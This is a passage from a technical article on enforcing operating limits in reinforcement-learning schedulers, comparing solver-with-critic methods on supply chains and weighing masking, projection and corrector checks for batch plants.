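Shengren and colleagues note that the solution time depends on the size of the critic, not the size of the energy system. Their critic has three layers of 64 units, so it needs up to 192 yes-or-no variables for a single hour. The complete 30-period schedule for Ramanujam and colleagues' batch plant needs only 90. For a plant that small and predictable, solving the whole schedule is simpler. The critic becomes useful when the future is uncertain or the horizon is too long for a solver, because it condenses everything after the present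 period into one estimate.

#### Supply chains

Burtea and Tsay's *Safe Deployment of Reinforcement Learning Using Deterministic Optimization of Trained Neural Networks* uses the solver in two ways. During training, the solver finds the feasible action with the highest critic value for each sampled state, and the policy network learns to imitate that action. The paper calls this method OMLT-DDPG, after the software that translates the network. In operation, a second algorithm, SAFE, bypasses the policy network and executes the solver's action.

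They tested both on a three-level supply chain with random customer demand and limited storage, using five random starts. These are the results after training, in the paper's scaled units. RCPO is an algorithm that uses a Lagrange multiplier.

| Method | Reward | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| OMLT-DDPG, policy network | 433.9 ± 23.9 | 40.3 ± 21.8 |
| SAFE, solver | 365.0 ± 35.4 | 0 |
| CPO | 359 ± 10.1 | 48.0 ± 8.8 |
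| TRPO | 340.7 ± 9.3 | 19.2 ± 5.8 |
| RCPO | 280.8 ± 19.3 | 36.3 ± 2.5 |

Only SAFE stayed within every limit. It earned 16% less reward than the policy network trained alongside the same critic, but that network earned its reward partly by placing orders that the warehouses couldn't hold. SAFE earned about as much as CPO.

Training needed 4,500 samples, compared with 6 million for CPO and TRPO. It took about three hours of computing instead of one, because the algorithm solves an optimisation problem for every sampled state. The extra computation is worthwhile only when the simulator is slow. Burtea and Tsay do not report how long each decision takes to compute.

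*Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* (Harsha, Jagmohan and colleagues, 2021) goes further and uses an integer programme for every decision, in training as well as in operation. The programme calculates the immediate profit from a known formula, averaged over sampled demand, and the network estimates only later profits. In supply chains with up to 20 retailers, the method beat other learning algorithms and common reorder rules by up to 14.7% on average.

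This arrangement also avoids the mismatch that arises when a solver takes over only after training and may choose actions that the policy network rarely tried. Because a solver searches for the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to find actions that the critic overestimates. Burtea and Tsay saw signs of such overestimation in one version of their critic, which at first overvalued large orders. These errors cost money but break no limits, since the limits don't depend on the critic. Running out of time doesn't break the limits either, provided the solver has found a feasible action by then.

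### Choosing between the methods

All these methods enforce only the limits the designer gives them. To prevent overflows, for example, they must account for pending deliveries, as a correction must.

| Method | Does it guarantee the limits it covers? | Computing per decision | Minimum batches | What it needs from a plant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping each task | Only limits that involve one task | Negligible | Cancels batches that are too small | Stocks and busy units |
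| Projection | Yes | A quadratic programme | Needs yes-or-no variables | Formulas for all limits |
| Mask on a list | Yes | One check per option | Works if the list includes idling | A yes-or-no check |
| Fraction with run-or-idle decision | Yes, if the ranges allow for other tasks | Negligible | Works | The largest batch that fits |
| Ray or generator mask | Yes | An edge search or a matrix product | Only after choosing which tasks run | A convex set with known geometry |
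| Redrawing | Yes, once a draw passes | Depends on the acceptance rate | Only after choosing which tasks run | A yes-or-no check |
| Normalising flow | No | One pass through a network | Only after choosing which tasks run | Feasible actions to learn from |
| Solver with critic | Yes, if it finds a solution | Under a second in the energy tests | Works | Formulas for all limits |

For a batch plant whose tasks rarely compete, the fraction with a run-or-idle decision is the obvious first choice, because it adds almost no overhead and removes most of the aliasing. Where many tasks share tanks, a solver with a critic handles the limits most completely but makes the system slower and more complicated. Redrawing suits limits that are easy to test but hard to write as formulas, and the test could be a short simulation of the next few hours. These recommendations are based on how the methods work,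 since the experiments above cover robots, networks, energy and supply chains but no batch plant with continuous batch sizes.

### Why keep a corrector anyway?

A proposal that is feasible when the agent calculates it can become infeasible before the plant executes it, for example if a reactor fails or an operator draws material by hand. The mask may also contain a mistake, such as an outdated vessel capacity.

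Solvers also work with small tolerances. If a solver accepts 0.00001 as zero and a reactor holds 100 tonnes, the rule that a batch may not exceed 100 times the on/off variable permits a batch of 0.001 tonnes in a reactor that is supposed to be idle. A check that rounds tiny batches to zero removes the problem.

The last check can be much simpler than a corrector that has to act in every period. It could cancel batches in a fixed order until the rest fit, because an arbitrary order does little harm if it is used only a few times a year. It must consider all tasks together, and it should read the plant's current stocks and equipment status itself instead of reusing the numbers used to compute the mask, because one wrong number would then cause errors in both.

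If the agent's proposals are feasible by design, the correction gap is normally zero and the agent needs no sanitisation penalty. Any gap indicates a fault in the model, the software or the sensors, and an engineer should look for the cause before retraining the agent.
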